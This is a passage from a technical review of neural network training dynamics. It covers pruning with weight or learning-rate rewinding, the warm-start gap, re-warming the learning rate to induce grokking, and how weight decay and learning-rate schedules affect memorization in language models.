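The correct answer is $\max(x, 0)$, so the neuron needs $a$ and $w$ to be positive with a product of 1. They assume that $a$ and $w$ start at equal size and that training takes infinitely small steps, which keeps the sizes equal. When $w$ is positive, the product $p = aw$ then follows

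$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2c\,|p|\,(1-p)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the inputs. If $p$ starts positive, it moves to 1 and the neuron learns the rule. If $p$ starts negative, it rises toward zero, but the factor $|p|$ slows it down so much that it never crosses. When $w$ is negative, the neuron responds only to negative inputs, for which the correct answer is zero, so it learns to output nothing. Only one of the four combinations of starting signs succeeds.

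Additional inputs help even if they are irrelevant to the answer, because they keep the neuron active on more examples. This lets $w$ change from negative to positive during training as long as $a$ is positive. Pruning then removes the irrelevant inputs. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the corrected sign, but resetting the weights to their starting values brings the wrong sign back. After correct pruning, resetting the weights fails for three of the four starting-sign combinations for $a$ and $w$, while learning-rate rewinding fails for two.

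This explains why keeping the trained weights can help, but not why raising the learning rate helps. The proof uses infinitely small steps, so the learning rate plays no part in it. A neuron that kept its weights and trained at a low rate would have the same advantage.

In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, learning-rate rewinding changed the signs of many weights in the first rounds of pruning, after which the signs mostly stayed fixed. With weight rewinding, signs kept flipping between rounds. When Gadhikar and Burkholz gave weight rewinding the signs and the choice of surviving weights from learning-rate rewinding, it performed as well as learning-rate rewinding, even though they still reset the sizes of the weights in every round. The signs and the choice of weights therefore seem to hold most of the information needed for this performance.

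They also flipped signs at random to test whether the networks would recover. When they flipped 30 percent of the signs in networks with 20 percent of their weights removed, learning-rate rewinding and weight rewinding both recovered fully on CIFAR-10, but neither did on CIFAR-100. Flipping 80 percent of the signs after removing 83 percent of the weights initially harmed learning-rate rewinding more than weight rewinding on CIFAR-100. The response might depend on how many weights remain, but the second test also flipped a much larger share of the signs.

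Sign changes are better evidence of reorganization than a change in the weight norm, because shrinking all the weights together changes the norm but not their signs. But sign changes don't distinguish general solutions from memorized ones, since weights could change sign when the network fits one wrongly labeled image as well as when it learns a useful feature.

Retraining can succeed without moving the network to a distant region. Gadhikar and Burkholz cite Paul and colleagues (2023), who attribute the success of repeated pruning with weight rewinding to linear connectivity between the networks from successive rounds. Renda and colleagues found that this method was nearly as accurate as learning-rate rewinding.

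### What recovery after pruning shows

A pruned network can regain its accuracy even if its remaining weights did not hold a general solution, as Le and Hua's experiments with random pruning suggest. They removed randomly chosen filters, which are groups of weights that detect a pattern, from a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. After retraining with a high learning rate, two pruned versions scored 73.5 and 73.1 percent. When they instead removed the smallest filters and fine-tuned the networks, the scores were 73.0 and 72.5 percent.

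With the same schedule, pruning filters by size beat pruning them at random, and random deletion of individual weights did much worse at high compression. But a better schedule could outweigh a worse choice of filters, so final accuracy depends on both what survived pruning and what the network learned afterward.

The weights that survive pruning sometimes hardly matter. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) found that networks pruned by whole filters or channels did about as well or better when retrained from random weights as when fine-tuned. Renda and colleagues saw a similar result for this kind of pruning. But when they removed individual weights, retraining from random values did poorly, so keeping the remaining weights or rewinding them to earlier values did help.

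A high learning rate can also erase the advantage of a good starting point. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* examined "winning tickets", pruned networks whose remaining weights are reset to their values at the start of training. On CIFAR, these original values gave better accuracy than new random ones only at a low learning rate of 0.01. At 0.1, accuracy was higher overall, but the original values gave no improvement. The learning rate most likely to repair a network may therefore also make the result depend least on the network's earlier state.

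Recovering accuracy after retraining is a poor test of whether the original network had memorized its data, because retraining uses the full training set with correct labels. Even a network that starts from a bad solution may learn a general one from that data. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 until it had memorized random labels, then trained it on the true labels with a high learning rate and the usual regularization. It reached the same accuracy as a network trained from scratch.

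### Experiments with wrong labels

Most of the restart and pruning experiments described above used image classifiers trained on ordinary labels, and measured accuracy, loss or the weights. They did not use random labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing them.

*Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022) compares learning-rate rewinding with extended training of the unpruned network, using CIFAR networks trained with up to 60 percent random labels. The comparison matters because repeated rewinding adds many epochs as well as removing weights. Extended training alone lowered the training loss, so a better fit after several rounds of rewinding may come partly from the extra epochs.

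*O2U-Net* (2019) comes closest to using restarts as a test for memorization. It raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles so that the network moves repeatedly between overfitting and underfitting, and it records the loss of every training example. Examples with a high average loss are more likely to have wrong labels.

This may work because, when a higher learning rate disturbs the network, gradients from the other cats in the training set support the features needed to classify a correctly labeled cat. A cat labeled "truck" has little such support, so the network easily loses the wrong answer and has to memorize it again. But an unusual cat with the correct label may behave the same way, so a high loss can indicate a difficult example as well as a wrong label.

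The method sorts examples within one network and doesn't judge the network as a whole. It also averages the loss over the cycles instead of comparing a restarted branch with a control. To adapt it, one could train a network until it fits a dataset with known wrong labels, raise the learning rate in one copy, and measure how much the loss increases on correctly and incorrectly labeled examples separately. If the loss consistently increased more on the mislabeled examples than on correctly labeled ones with the same initial loss, the size of the increase would distinguish memorized examples from the rest. Applying the result to a network with no known wrong labels would still require a way to tell memorized examples from merely difficult ones.

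## Can a higher learning rate late in training replace features learned too early?

A network trained first on a small or mislabeled dataset and then on a full, correct one often does worse on new examples than a network trained only on the full dataset. Several groups have tried to repair such networks by raising the learning rate, hoping that larger steps will replace the features (the patterns that neurons respond to) learned from the earlier data. If that works, the same change might replace the features of a memorized solution with those of a general one.

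### Two problems called loss of plasticity

Researchers use "loss of plasticity" both for networks that can no longer fit new data and for networks that fit new data but generalize less well than a fresh network would.

The best-known evidence that networks can stop learning comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). They trained a convolutional network on a long series of tasks, each with two kinds of ImageNet photograph to tell apart, such as cats and houses. The network reached up to 88 percent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear model or worse at all three learning rates shown.

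Those figures are accuracies on test images, so they don't show directly that the network had trouble fitting its training data. Another of their experiments tests this more directly. A network was trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, once each, with the pixels rearranged, and this was repeated with a new rearrangement each time, up to 800 times. Its accuracy during each pass rose over the first few rearrangements and then fell steadily, so it was learning new tasks more slowly.

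In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on part of a dataset, in some runs with up to half of the labels randomized, and then on the whole dataset with correct labels. The networks reached near-perfect training accuracy, but those first trained on less data or noisier labels did worse on test images. Methods designed to keep networks able to fit new data made the training loss fall faster, but none improved test accuracy.

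Only poorer generalization bears directly on memorization, because a network that can't fit its training data hasn't memorized them.

### The warm-start gap

A warm start means beginning to train on a new dataset from the weights of an earlier run. (A warm restart, by contrast, raises the learning rate and keeps the data the same.) Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on half of a dataset until it converged, and then on all of it. They compared it with a fresh network trained on the full dataset from the start. Both kinds of network fitted their training data, but their accuracy on new images differed:

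| Dataset and optimizer | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, gradient descent | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN), gradient descent | 89.4% | 87.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN), Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |

These accuracies are low for CIFAR because the experiment used a small fixed learning rate of 0.001 and no data augmentation. A warm start lowered accuracy by less than one point on each of the three datasets for logistic regression, a linear model whose loss has no poor local minima to get stuck in.

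*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) attributes the gap to memorization, and describes the warm-started network as trapped in a region where it memorizes without learning robust features. But Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, found that training with Adam for five to ten epochs on half of CIFAR-10 was enough to produce a gap. The network had not fitted that half perfectly by then, so the gap doesn't require complete memorization.

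A network that classifies 74 percent of new photographs correctly has also learned a lot that generalizes. The two solutions in the warm-start comparison both generalize partly and differ only in degree, so the warm-start gap is a less clear case than a grokking network on its plateau.

### Shrinking the old weights

Ash and Adams found a simple remedy, called shrink and perturb. Before training on the new data, they shrink every weight and add a little random noise $p$:

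$$\theta \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta + p, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

In a test on a dataset that grew by 1,000 images at a time, the network with $\gamma = 0.6$ was as accurate as one retrained from scratch after every addition, and it trained much faster.

Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident without changing most of its answers. In a network with $L$ layers, no normalization and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by $\gamma$ multiplies the output scores by $\gamma^L$. Suppose such a network has three layers and scores the correct one of two classes 10 points higher than the other, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.99995. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the lead falls to $10 \times 0.6^3 = 2.16$ and the probability to 0.90. The gradient on the scores is proportional to one minus this probability, so it grows from 0.00005 to 0.10.

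A warm-started network already fits the old images, so nearly all of its gradient comes from the new ones. Shrinking the weights makes the old images contribute again. Ash and Adams suggest that restoring this balance closes the gap.

Shrinking the weights also makes each step larger relative to them. Under Adam, multiplying the weights by 0.6 raises the effective learning rate by a factor of about 1.7, so the benefit could come from smaller weights, less confident predictions or larger steps. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) reports that rescaling the weights beat shrink and perturb in a similar warm-start test. The noise that shrink and perturb adds may be unnecessary, but this result doesn't distinguish between the three explanations.

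### Raising the rate for the new data

Ash and Adams also varied the batch size and the learning rate (from 0.001 to 0.1) in both stages of training. Some warm-started networks did as well as fresh ones but took about as long to train. Their final weights correlated little with their weights from the first stage, and Ash and Adams conclude that these networks had forgotten what they had learned there.

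Adding strong random noise to the warm-started weights gave a similar result. Accuracy recovered to 54.4 percent, close to the 55.2 percent of networks trained from scratch, but training took 165 minutes, compared with 34 for training from scratch.

Berariu and colleagues found that a tenfold higher learning rate in the second stage substantially reduced the gap. They suggest that early training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant detail in images, which lowers the gradient noise later, so the network settles too soon in a poor solution. A higher rate would amplify the remaining noise. They call the result encouraging but say the explanation needs more evidence.

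In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and then on the full dataset for 160 epochs. The learning rate began at 0.1 and fell by 3 percent per epoch. When the learning rate kept falling through the switch to the full dataset, the pretrained network did worse than a newly initialized one. Resetting the rate to 0.1 at the switch removed the gap. When the first stage used blurred images instead, the reset removed most of the gap.

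The learning rate schedule explains much of this. After 140 epochs on the small dataset, the rate has fallen to 0.0014. Without a reset, the learning rates over the next 160 epochs add up to only about a seventieth of what they would with one. With the reset, the network trains on the full dataset for as long as the fresh network does, and at the same rates. It might well end up as good as the fresh network, whatever it had learned before.

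Resetting the learning rate doesn't always work. In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues taught a ResNet-18 the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time, and reset the learning rate to 0.1 whenever they added classes. At first the network did better than one retrained from scratch. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 it was 5 percent less accurate. Re-initializing a few little-used neurons throughout training eliminated this gap in accuracy.

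### Grokking on demand

Lyle and colleagues propose that the warm-start gap and the plateau in grokking both occur because a network fits its data using unsuitable features and then stops changing them. In grokking, these are mostly the random features the network started with. After a warm start, they are features learned from the earlier data. Raising the effective learning rate after it has fallen (re-warming) should make the features change again.

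Lyle and colleagues also add normalization layers and regularly rescale each layer's weights to their original norm, because growing weights would weaken each step. The learning rate setting then directly controls the effective rate. They measure feature change by tracking how much the similarities between the network's responses to different inputs shift over time, and how many neurons switch on or off for the same inputs.

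The researchers trained a small transformer on addition modulo 117, using 20 percent of the 13,689 pairs. Networks in this setup typically fit their training pairs within 1,000 steps. They then kept the learning rate too low for grokking for varying periods of up to several hundred thousand steps. Finally, they raised it to a peak over 1,000 steps and lowered it along a cosine curve.

With a peak learning rate of 0.01, the features changed and the network soon solved new addition problems perfectly, even after the longest wait. With a peak of 0.001, the features changed much less and the network didn't grok.

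This is strong evidence that the change affects the outcome. But the increase brought on grokking no matter when in the plateau it came, so the result doesn't show that the response depends on the network's state. Lin and Wang's small pulses of weight decay had orderly effects only from partway along the plateau. An increase to 0.01 may be strong enough to hide such differences between states.

The networks may also have learned something general before the learning rate increased. The random split often put a sum such as 3 + 5 in the training set and 5 + 3 in the test set. A network that has memorized its training pairs and gives the same answer in either order gets about 20 percent of the test pairs right, while guessing gets less than 1 percent right. Low test accuracy in this experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a network had learned a small part of the rule.

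### When features change but accuracy does not

Lyle and colleagues trained transformers with layer normalization and fixed weight norms at a high effective learning rate, and the networks never generalized. Transformers of the same kind without layer normalization had grokked quickly.

The researchers trace the failure to the attention layer, which sets how much each position in the input draws on the others. Layer normalization made its inputs much larger than usual. Attention then concentrated on very few positions, which made it hard to train. An unconstrained network could have compensated by shrinking some of its attention weights, but the fixed norms prevented that. The networks grokked when the researchers added scale decay, their term for weight decay on the scale factors inside the normalization layers. All the networks in the on-demand experiment had scale decay.

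Lyle and colleagues conclude that for a network to generalize, its features must change, and its loss landscape must be one where those changes lead to a general solution. Otherwise, the network can change its features and only move from one poor solution to another. An experimenter who raised the learning rate in such a network and saw no gain in test accuracy could wrongly conclude that the rate was still too low, or that the data contained no rule to learn.

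### Re-warming image classifiers

Lyle and colleagues then tested whether re-warming the learning rate could replace features learned from real data. They trained convolutional networks on 10, 50 or 100 percent of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full dataset for another 70 with a new learning-rate cycle. When they constrained the weight norms, all three groups reached the same final accuracy.

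Removing either the constraint on the norms or the re-warming made the results worse, and networks with neither did worst. Without the constraint, the same learning-rate cycle produced updates about as large as with it, but the features changed noticeably less in the second stage. A schedule with five cycles also closed the gap when the new images arrived halfway through the third cycle, so the increase in learning rate didn't have to coincide with their arrival.

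Some networks needed a larger increase. When the researchers gave different layers different learning rates, returning to the original rate sometimes left a gap. Raising the rate to up to ten times its first-stage peak closed that gap. The increase needed to change a network therefore depends on details of its training that have little to do with whether it memorized its data.

### Mixed results in video games

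In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its own actions, so its training data change as its behavior changes. Lyle and colleagues repeatedly cycled the learning rate while training networks to play Atari games with two standard algorithms, DQN and Rainbow.

When Rainbow updated its network once for every four steps of play, the effects varied from game to game. Cycling the learning rate generally beat keeping it constant and beat periodically resetting part of the network, but it did no better overall than a single gradual decay. Lyle and colleagues infer that the benefit came mostly from spending enough time at useful learning rates, and that raising the rate again later added little.

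With one update per step of play, cycling the learning rate helped DQN in several games but made training unstable in others, such as Seaquest. Stopping the cycles after 40 million frames and keeping the rate low afterward gave large and more consistent gains for both algorithms. Game scores don't separate memorized solutions from general ones, so we can learn little from these results about which features the higher rate replaced.

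### Other rate increases in grokking

In most comparisons of whole runs, higher learning rates shorten the plateau. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sums the gap between training and test accuracy over each run that eventually generalizes, and finds that the total falls markedly as the learning rate rises. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues also saw shorter delays at higher rates when they penalized a different measure of weight size.

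But a higher rate can lead to memorization. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, trained networks with Adam on 20 percent of all additions modulo 127. The networks generalized at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but ended up memorizing at 0.005. Lyle and colleagues used nearly the same task and the same share of pairs, yet their transformer needed a peak learning rate above 0.001 to generalize. The two studies used different architectures, and a rate that is high for one network may be low for another. Kataria found that the effect of the learning rate on grokking time depends on the amount of data and the width of the network.

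Informal experiments from an online discussion of grokking show that the effects of raising the learning rate mid-run can be unpredictable. In one, raising it tenfold at step 300 of a modular addition run made the network generalize at about step 450 instead of about step 2,000. Without the increase, the network didn't fully fit its training data until step 500, so the increase came before it had finished memorizing.

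In modular division, raising the learning rate fivefold at about the point where the network began to generalize destroyed its progress, although using the higher rate from the start worked very well. Increases never helped on a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects. These small, quick tests can't establish how often an increase helps, but they suggest that a higher rate can disrupt a general solution while it is forming.

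### Weight norm or effective learning rate?

Lyle and colleagues argue that the effective learning rate controls grokking, and that the weight norm matters because it changes that rate. Their evidence comes from transformers without layer normalization. When the norm could vary, the networks generalized consistently only with strong weight decay, and the learning rate had a larger effect than weight decay. When they periodically rescaled the weights to their original norm, the networks generalized quickly with every random seed.

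The rival account also predicts that result. According to Truong and colleagues, networks memorize by increasing their weight norm, and a lower norm speeds up grokking. Rescaling the weights to their original norm would prevent that growth, so the networks should generalize sooner.

Truong and colleagues' clamp experiment better separates the effect of the norm from that of the learning rate. Raising the norm by about half increased the delay before generalization about 19-fold, while an eightfold change in the learning rate changed it roughly twofold.

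If the effective rate under Adam, $\eta/\|\theta\|$, controlled the delay, networks with a higher effective rate should generalize sooner. Two of the clamped conditions contradict this:

| Learning rate | Weight norm | Effective rate | Steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 46.4 | 0.000022 | 1,492 |
| 0.008 | 71.0 | 0.000113 | 16,893 |

The effective learning rate in the second row is five times as high, yet the networks took 11 times as long. The effective learning rate therefore can't be the main control in this kind of network.

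However, the clamped network had no normalization layers, so the formula for the effective rate isn't exact, and larger weights also produce larger outputs. The signal passes through three sets of weights, so making each 1.5 times as large could more than triple the outputs. The long delays may come from this change in output scale and confidence.

The clamp had much less effect in a transformer with layer normalization. Lyle and colleagues also used normalized networks in their on-demand grokking experiments, where a higher learning rate induced grokking while the weight norms stayed fixed. The most likely explanation is that the weight norm matters most when it sets the scale of the output, and the effective learning rate matters most when normalization removes that effect.

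Even the on-demand experiment doesn't isolate the effective learning rate. Those networks needed weight decay on their normalization scales to generalize, and common versions of AdamW multiply the decay by the learning rate. If Lyle and colleagues' code works that way, raising the learning rate also made the scales shrink faster. A control could lower the decay as the learning rate rises, so that their product stays constant.

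Other attempts to fix the size of a network's signals give mixed results:

- In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), a transformer with internal signals of fixed length generalized after about 2,400 to 2,480 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, with or without weight decay. This suggests that decay matters less once the architecture limits size directly.
- *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) combined a similar constraint with starting weights built from a few regular waves, which suit modular arithmetic. All ten runs generalized on addition modulo 97, but none did on addition modulo 59.

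The total norm may also be too crude a measure, since Singh and colleagues saw it rise in networks that generalized. *Grokking Can Be Steered* got better results by measuring the amount of weight that the training data don't constrain. Across nine setups with three seeds each, this measure separated the networks that had grokked from those that hadn't, without overlap, but only at the end of training, when test accuracy separated them too.

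### Did the higher rate reveal a general solution or create one?

Suppose an experimenter takes a network that fits its training data perfectly, raises the learning rate to 0.01, and finds that the network then solves new problems. This shows that the network could change, but not that it already had a general solution before the increase, because training at the higher rate may have created the solution that the experimenter was trying to detect.

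In Lyle and colleagues' grokking experiment, the networks had spent up to several hundred thousand steps with poor test accuracy before the learning rate increase. The higher rate may have led them to learn the rule almost from scratch, or to complete a partial rule like the one Nanda and colleagues found during the plateau in their own experiment. The measures of feature change can't distinguish these cases because they record how much the features changed, not what they compute.

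The result also depends on how far the learning rate is raised. With a peak of 0.001, a network that has memorized its training data keeps its poor solution, which could be mistaken for a stable one. The same kind of network learns to generalize with a peak of 0.01. Warm-started image classifiers also respond to re-warming, even though they already classify most new images correctly, so a strong response doesn't by itself show that a network has memorized its data.

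Timing could provide some evidence of what a network had learned before its learning rate was raised. If a re-warmed network already held a useful part of the rule, it should usually generalize sooner than a fresh network given the same data and learning-rate schedule. Ash and Adams made a similar comparison with image classifiers. The warm-started networks that generalized as well as fresh ones needed about as much training, so at those settings the earlier weights saved little or no training.

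## What do these changes show in language models?

A grokking network trains repeatedly on the same few thousand examples. It fits them all early in the run, and an experimenter can start a branch soon afterward. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, the model trains on most passages about once. Its training data includes new passages until the end of the run, so it never finishes fitting the data, and no plateau follows.

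### Memorized text fades by itself

Language models also forget examples they were trained on. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed benchmark questions into the training text of a model with 124 million weights, repeating some of them 144 times, and held out 10,000 others. The difference in loss between the two sets measures memorization separately from general ability. The added questions appeared in the second 2.5 billion tokens of training. After another 12.5 billion tokens of new text, the model answered them no more accurately than the held-out ones.

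When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying new text, forgetting stopped early and the loss difference leveled off above zero. This helps explain why memorized solutions last so long in grokking runs, where the same examples are repeated. In pretraining, the control copy forgets too, so comparing a branch with the control can only show whether a change makes the model forget faster or slower.

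Models also memorize different passages at different times. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints, and found that much of the memorization happened very early, before basic generalization appeared. *Position* (2026) cites work in which models absorbed text most readily 10 to 20 percent of the way through training. It lists predicting which passages a model will memorize as an open problem.

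A model can also learn a rule before it memorizes its training examples, the reverse of grokking. A small GPT did this with a parity rule in *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), so its later checkpoints were the ones that had memorized. Setting weight decay to 0.3 or 1 from the start of training delayed memorization considerably but left rule learning mostly intact.

### Grokking in near-single-pass pretraining

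In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) looked for delayed generalization in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights that sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, called experts. Across ten checkpoints from its public training run, they tracked 10,000 training passages and 10,000 test examples in each of four areas: math, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

They counted a passage as memorized from the checkpoint at which its loss became low and stayed near its final value. To measure generalization, they gave each checkpoint some light training in following instructions and then tested it on benchmarks. Finally, they grouped passages by when the model memorized them, grouped questions by when its answers became permanently correct, and matched groups with similar text. These are the results for math:

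| Passages memorized from step | Matched questions correct from step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

The researchers call this local grokking because each group of data has its own delay. But the grouping produces the sudden rise in accuracy. A question belongs to the 490,000 group only if the model got it wrong at the checkpoint before step 490,000 and right at every checkpoint from then on, so the group's accuracy has to jump at that step, however gradually the model learned. The delay is more informative, but only if the matched passages teach what the questions test.

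A low loss is also weak evidence of memorization, since a model can predict an easy passage well without having stored it. Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge that the loss on a passage may level off before the model has read it. The loss on some of the passages they count as memorized may therefore reflect general ability.

They also tracked which experts the model used for each passage. After the loss leveled off, the sequences of experts became more similar across passages, and the choice of experts for each passage became more consistent from layer to layer. Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark results. The study observed an existing run without changing any settings, so it can't support any of the three claims, but its measures could serve as outcomes in a branch experiment.

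### Weight decay with many passes and with one

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues showed in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024) that weight decay plays different roles depending on whether a network sees its training data many times or only once. They trained a ResNet-18 on between 10,000 and 5 million images with the same total amount of training, so the network saw the smallest set about 500 times and the largest once. Decay lowered test error in both cases. With many passes, the network still fitted its training data perfectly, but decay helped it generalize better. With one pass, training and test performance were already almost equal, and decay only made training slightly more effective.

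They found the same in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. Even without weight decay, its loss on new text was almost equal to its training loss, but decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final training loss. The researchers then trained the model without decay, adjusting the learning rate at every step to reproduce the effective learning rate of the runs with decay. The loss curves matched throughout, as long as training used full 32-bit precision. In this model, then, decay affected the loss by making the effective steps larger, and there was little overall memorization for it to remove.

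Cutting the learning rate can reveal a language model's progress. When D'Angelo and colleagues continued training at a tiny learning rate, a model that began with a higher loss than another could end with a lower one. As with image classifiers, the cut removed noise that had hidden how good the weights were. It showed how well the model could predict text, but not how much text it had memorized.

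### Weight decay and later fine-tuning

Weight decay in pretraining also affects how well a model learns afterward. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with different decay strengths and then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a specific task). Six of the twelve tasks were in step-by-step reasoning, five in language understanding and common sense, and one in safety. The table shows which of the tested decay values gave the lowest loss on new text after pretraining and which gave the best average result on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

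| Model | Training tokens per weight | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last model, validation loss was 2.6088 with the usual weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3, and 2.7064 with 1.0. But the two models with stronger decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Judged by pretraining loss alone, the stronger decay would have seemed harmful.

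For the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per weight, Han and colleagues also compared each finished model's loss on its training text with its loss on new text. The gap shrank steadily as weight decay increased, so the models with more decay retained less of their particular training data. This may be one reason they adapted better, but stronger decay also made information easier to read from the models' activations and simplified their attention layers.

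Every pretraining run kept weight decay fixed from the start, so these experiments don't show what changing it mid-run would do. The effect may also depend on the stage of training. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that changing weight decay during fine-tuning had only a small, noisy effect on the loss.

### A true branch with planted questions

Bordt and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the branch design. Just after their 124-million-parameter model had trained on the planted questions, they continued training it with four weight decay strengths, changing nothing else. Stronger decay made the model forget the questions faster. The forgetting curves cover 62,500 steps at a decay of 0.1 and 120 steps at the strongest setting.

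Weight decay alone would erase an old update at the same rate that it shrinks a weight that gets no gradient updates. The model forgot faster than that at all four weight decay strengths, so decay can't be the only cause. In a run without any decay, the model still forgot, though somewhat more slowly.

Weight decay shrinks all old updates at the same rate, including those that taught the model grammar. The model keeps relearning grammar from new text, but it forgets the planted questions because they don't appear again. Decay can therefore separate memorized from general knowledge only if training continues on fresh data.

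The outcome measured in these branches was the difference in loss between planted and held-out questions. That difference also shrinks if strong decay makes the model equally bad at both, which could well happen at a setting that acts within 120 steps. Reporting the held-out loss for each branch would show whether the model kept its general ability. All the branches began at the same checkpoint, so they don't test whether the response depends on the model's state.

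### The learning rate and recall

At a higher learning rate, a model learns more each time it reads a passage, but it also overwrites more of what it learned before. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) proposes this to explain why the Pythia models' memorization right after reading a passage was highest when the learning rate was high, while their lasting memorization was stronger for passages read late, when the rate was low. The study analyzed existing training runs, so other differences between early and late training could also contribute.

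Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, tested the effect of timing directly. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to classify bank customers' requests. They planted 64 customers with random four-digit codes among the 10,003 training examples. Each customer appeared eight times, in the first, middle or last fifth of training.

They measured recall by ranking the true code among all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave it. If the true code has rank $r$, its exposure is

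$$\log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 r$$

The table shows median exposure at the end of training. The maximum exposure is 13.29, when the true code ranks first. Random guessing gives a median of about 1.

| When the codes appeared | Constant learning rate | Cosine decay |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, the model remembered recent codes best, but with cosine decay it barely learned the last ones. On a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the learning rate averages about 3 percent of its peak over the last fifth of training, so eight appearances of a code have little effect.

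Across 129 fine-tuned checkpoints, accuracy on new requests stayed between 91.3 and 93.9 percent, up from 56 percent before fine-tuning, while recall ranged from near chance to perfect. A model can therefore perform well on new examples with almost any amount of memorization of particular facts.

Each schedule was set from the start, so this isn't a branch experiment. The researchers also chose the two schedules for task performance, so the learning rates may have differed in more than shape. They matched the peak rates in a second experiment with four models that read screenshots. Later appearances again raised exposure under a constant rate and lowered it under cosine decay, in every model and every random seed.

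Other fine-tuning results fit the idea that a model stores less when it is trained with small steps. In one dataset of *TRAP* (2026), Pythia models trained at lower learning rates assigned lower probability to private details, even at the same training loss. Larger steps make a model more confident about everything it has trained on, which explains part of the difference.

In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated a small set of code, math, encyclopedia or medical text up to seven times during pretraining. In different runs, the learning rate began to fall at the start, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or never. The earlier it fell, the fewer repetitions it took before loss on new text from the same domain got worse. They suggest that a model fits repeated passages more closely when the learning rate is low. But they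 didn't measure verbatim recall, and lowering the rate early also reduces the total amount of learning, so memorization is only one possible cause.

Chang and colleagues' experiments with invented facts come closest to changing the learning rate partway through training and measuring recall separately. The researchers trained OLMo-7B on the facts, starting from checkpoints at 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. When the passages were repeated word for word, forgetting of exact sentences was slower from the last checkpoint than from the first, with 0.20 of the gain lost per tenfold increase in steps instead of 0.26. For combined facts, the loss was 0.16 instead of 0.18.

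The last checkpoint forgot more slowly because the schedule had lowered its learning rate, not because the model's state had changed by that stage of training. When Chang and colleagues gave all three checkpoints the same constant rate, the last one no longer forgot more slowly.

None of these studies re-warms the learning rate in one copy of a pretrained model, keeps the schedule unchanged in another, and measures verbatim recall separately from performance on new text. They therefore don't show whether re-warming erases memorized passages before it harms general ability.

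### How far the three claims hold at this scale

There is direct evidence for the first claim, that the change affects the outcome. In Bordt and colleagues' branched training runs, changing the weight decay changed how fast a small language model forgot planted text, although the runs don't show whether weight decay leaves the model's general ability intact.

Evidence supports the second claim, that the response depends on the model's state, for loss but not for recall. Arefin and colleagues found that temporary decay helped language models early in training and hurt them late, and Merrill and colleagues found that larger batches became less harmful as training went on. For recall, Chang and colleagues' constant-rate control shows that a difference between checkpoints can come entirely from the learning rate.

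The third claim has no support yet, and it needs rewording for language models. A model that predicts new text well can also reproduce some passages word for word, so researchers would have to test individual passages or facts instead of the whole model.

Two models from Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments would suit such a test. GPT-OSS-20B learned to copy the code when it was visible in the input during training. It copied substituted codes perfectly, but when the input hid the original codes at test time, their median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances. When the input hid the codes during training, median exposure reached its maximum by 16 appearances. The first model produces the codes by a general rule, and the second produces them from memory. Changing the same setting partway through training in both would show whether they respond differently.

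## How can the verdict of such a test be checked?

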